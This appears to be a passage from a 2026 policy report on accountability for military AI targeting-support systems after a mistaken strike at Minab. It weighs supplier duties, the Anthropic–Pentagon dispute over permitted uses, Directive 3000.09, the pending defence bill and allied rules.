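The Pentagon does not seem close to such a division of duties. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO report from October on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the 10 officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and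 most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, so the survey doesn't show how fielded systems in general perform. The staffing shortage is stronger evidence. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised the division that helps teach the tenets to hire 10 people, but it had filled only three posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not a department instruction.

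According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a September 2026 Pentagon memo on defences against drones gives every approval hurdle a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for escalating disputes. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo does not cover decision support, but its method would suit a target database well, with an owner and a deadline for every old entry. Approvals should also require a signed explanation, because if only refusals need one, approving is the easier choice for a tired official.

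### What suppliers have to answer for

Palantir denied responsibility for the data behind the Minab strike, but some Central Command staff had expected its software to flag old intelligence. A contract could prevent this kind of misunderstanding by listing which checks the software makes and which it leaves to users, and the software could show the same list on screen. The contract could also require the supplier to announce every change of model, keep old versions available to investigators and report faults that other customers find.

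Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the Pentagon could require suppliers to declare any limits on how well people can interpret their systems and to provide "faithful and human-readable reasoning traces". The Pentagon can reasonably ask for the declaration. Faithful traces are much harder to guarantee, because a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Investigators should keep the traces but treat them as leads to follow up.

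Victims can rarely enforce a supplier's duties in American courts. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned when he could not escape from a crashed helicopter. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose faults.

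US courts can also reject a suit because it arose from combat. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected on this ground claims by relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 against both the United States and companies that had helped build the combat system aboard the USS Vincennes. Courts have disagreed about how far this protection extends to a contractor that has broken its contract or disobeyed military instructions. A supplier of targeting software would therefore have a strong defence if the bakers' families sued, though the government could still enforce the contract or sue over test results that the supplier knew were false.

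### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers may also want a say in how armed forces use their products. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology company. Anthropic challenged them in court in March.

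The administration then wrote its position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads this as an order to drop AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. That reading is plausible, although the memorandum refers more broadly to a pattern of conduct.

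The government has a good argument that a company outside the chain of command, with no view of the battlefield, should not be able to switch off a headquarters' software during an operation. The ban on unapproved changes would also help traceability, since officials would have to know when a supplier altered a model. But a supplier may know that its model is unreliable at a task, and the Pentagon could require it to disclose this in the same contract that permits every lawful use and forbids sudden shutdowns.

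Neither of the uses Anthropic refused was at issue in Minab. Maven provided recommendations to the people who approved the attacks, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered that use. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would do little to settle who checks old target records.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Trump's June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, but no revised version appears to be public as of 4 December 2026.

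The directive does not cover most decision support, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It does cover guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It therefore applies to a program that recognises tanks when the program is built into a missile, but not when an analyst uses it on a computer.

The Department of Defense sets useful duties for the weapons that the directive covers. Developers must test them realistically against an enemy who adapts. Relevant personnel must be able to audit the data sources, and officials must watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests. If that last duty applied to Maven, replacing its language model would have been an obvious reason to retest the platform.

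One remedy would be to change what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the present definitions. Treating Maven as a weapon would subject it to the testing duties, but might also extend them to mapping and supply tools that share the platform. A separate chapter of the directive for software that recommends targets would be easier to apply. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly want the directive to include guidelines on human oversight of decision support.

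Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one said that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities. But the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and has an approval procedure for weapons that select and engage targets without further human action.

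Targeting doctrine applies to decision support, but the public can read only the outdated 2018 edition. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. In the new text, the Pentagon anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. It also warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the text does not include any. Without access to the revision, outsiders cannot tell whether staff who followed it would have had to check a site like the school in Minab.

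### The 2027 defence bill

Congress may impose some of these duties through the annual defence authorization bill. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version would require covered systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic", give human controllers adequate monitoring data and allow people to intervene. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Testers would have to establish that systems work against adaptive enemies, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting the budget of the office responsible for this testing by two-thirds. The provisions concern both autonomous weapons and military AI, so their effect on Maven would depend on which systems the final text covers.

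Accounts differ somewhat on where the language came from. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe it as an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would write Directive 3000.09 into law. Liang traces most of it to a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts to a bill that Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee approved the whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and a lack of transparency over the war with Iran.

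Senate Democrats then blocked the bill in July in protest against that war, according to War on the Rocks. The vote to begin debate was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes required. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July. That version would direct the Pentagon to update its policy and consider many of the same issues, but would leave far more to the department.

*Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reported on 17 November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise and that there was still no final text. The bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will then control the committees, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. The accountability provisions might therefore do better in a new bill if this one fails, though a new bill would take months.

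Passing a law may not be enough. According to War on the Rocks, the administration has refused to follow some directions in last year's defence act or has denied Congress's authority to limit its power. If it did the same with a new law, Congress would have to rely on hearings, funding or impeachment. A duty to keep records is especially hard to enforce this way, because lawmakers without access to classified logs may not know when one is missing.

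### Allied and international rules

Britain's defence ministry requires "appropriate human oversight" of AI under a policy from November 2024, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for appropriate judgment and care, clear human responsibility, and traceability. These phrases could all apply to decision support, but an investigator would need more specific rules to show that a particular officer had broken one.

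International talks have focused on autonomous weapons. The Cove notes that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at UN talks on those weapons in September 2025. The REAIM summits cover military AI more widely, but their declarations are not binding. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the closing declaration; the United States and China did not. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, which is not binding either. No treaty specifically requires a state to keep a log of its targeting software's recommendations.

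### The case for new duties and the Pentagon's reply

The IAPS memo has the most detailed proposals for decision support. Besides a named accountable person, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want logs, mandatory legal reviews, training in how these systems fail, and careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage of targeting. Giving each of 5,000 targets a day three half-hour reviews would require more than 300 reviewers on duty around the clock. To meet this demand, a force would have to hire many more people or attack more slowly. The prospect of slower attacks may be part of why the demand appeals to critics.

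On the 2023 REAIM panel, Neil Davison, a scientific and policy adviser in the ICRC's legal division, emphasised the conditions for using a system. He said people should cross-check its outputs, know from testing where it fails, and have the time and information to question it. He wondered whether the need for human judgment limits speed. He left open whether decision support needs new law, but said the ICRC was clear that autonomous weapons need new rules. His approach is easier to adapt to different kinds of target than a fixed review at every stage, but a hurried command could also more easily interpret it loosely.

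In their Just Security article *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome efforts in Congress to regulate military AI but see important gaps in the protection of civilians. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urges lawmakers to put robust safeguards into the 2027 bill.

The Pentagon argues against more constraints partly because of the disadvantages of delay. The White House blames "undue bureaucracy" for slowing the adoption of AI and argues that precise operations can reduce harm to civilians. Officials also say that responsibility is already clear. The official who spoke to NOTUS placed it with a tool's operator and the military chain of command, not with the software.

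The argument about delay is strong when a base is under attack but weak when the target is a building that will still be there next week, so rules could require more evidence for fixed sites than for incoming missiles. The argument about responsibility is correct that software cannot be held responsible, but a chain of command does not include the engineer who set a threshold or, in many cases, the agency that owns the database. The June memorandum's section on accountability makes commanders and agency heads answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties. Those protections are for Americans, and the section does not mention mistaken targets.

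### Which failures the measures would have caught

Past strikes and shootdowns give a rough test of the proposals. Some of these cases involved no AI, but the same mistakes can occur with it.

| Measure | Failure it might have prevented | Failure it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| An owner and a recheck date for every target record | Minab, where the entry was years out of date | Kabul, where people misread live video |
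| Protected-site lists that reach the attacking crew | Kunduz, where the crew could not consult the list | Minab, if the list did not include the school |
| Evidence from outside the system | Minab, and some mistaken names on Lavender's list | Barisha, where the vehicle was real and there was little time to learn who was in it |
| Realistic tests of the whole system | The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq | Minab, unless testers had planted outdated records |
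| A limit on targets per reviewer | Some of the errors that 20-second checks let through in Gaza | Belgrade, where reviewers shared the same wrong data |

No single measure covers every case. Data checks would have helped most in Minab, and they are among the least controversial proposals because people can accept them without agreeing on what human control means. But they would not have helped the family in Kabul, where a reviewer with the power to challenge the interpretation of the video might have.

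The table omits logs and a named accountable officer because neither would have directly stopped a first mistake. Fear of having to explain a strike might have made someone check the target again, though this is hard to predict. Both measures mainly help prevent the next mistake. If Central Command had a complete log of the Minab decision, investigators could see whether anyone opened the target's folder, how long they spent on it, and whether other targets had equally old entries. Commanders could then suspend those targets within days, without waiting for an inquiry to finish.

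The Senate's proposed incident repository would share such findings with other commands. A shared record of the outdated target data in Syria a decade before Minab might have led other commands to check their own lists. But the GAO's 2020 warning was public, and the database had not been replaced by 2026, so a repository would probably achieve little unless a named official had to respond to each entry by a fixed date.
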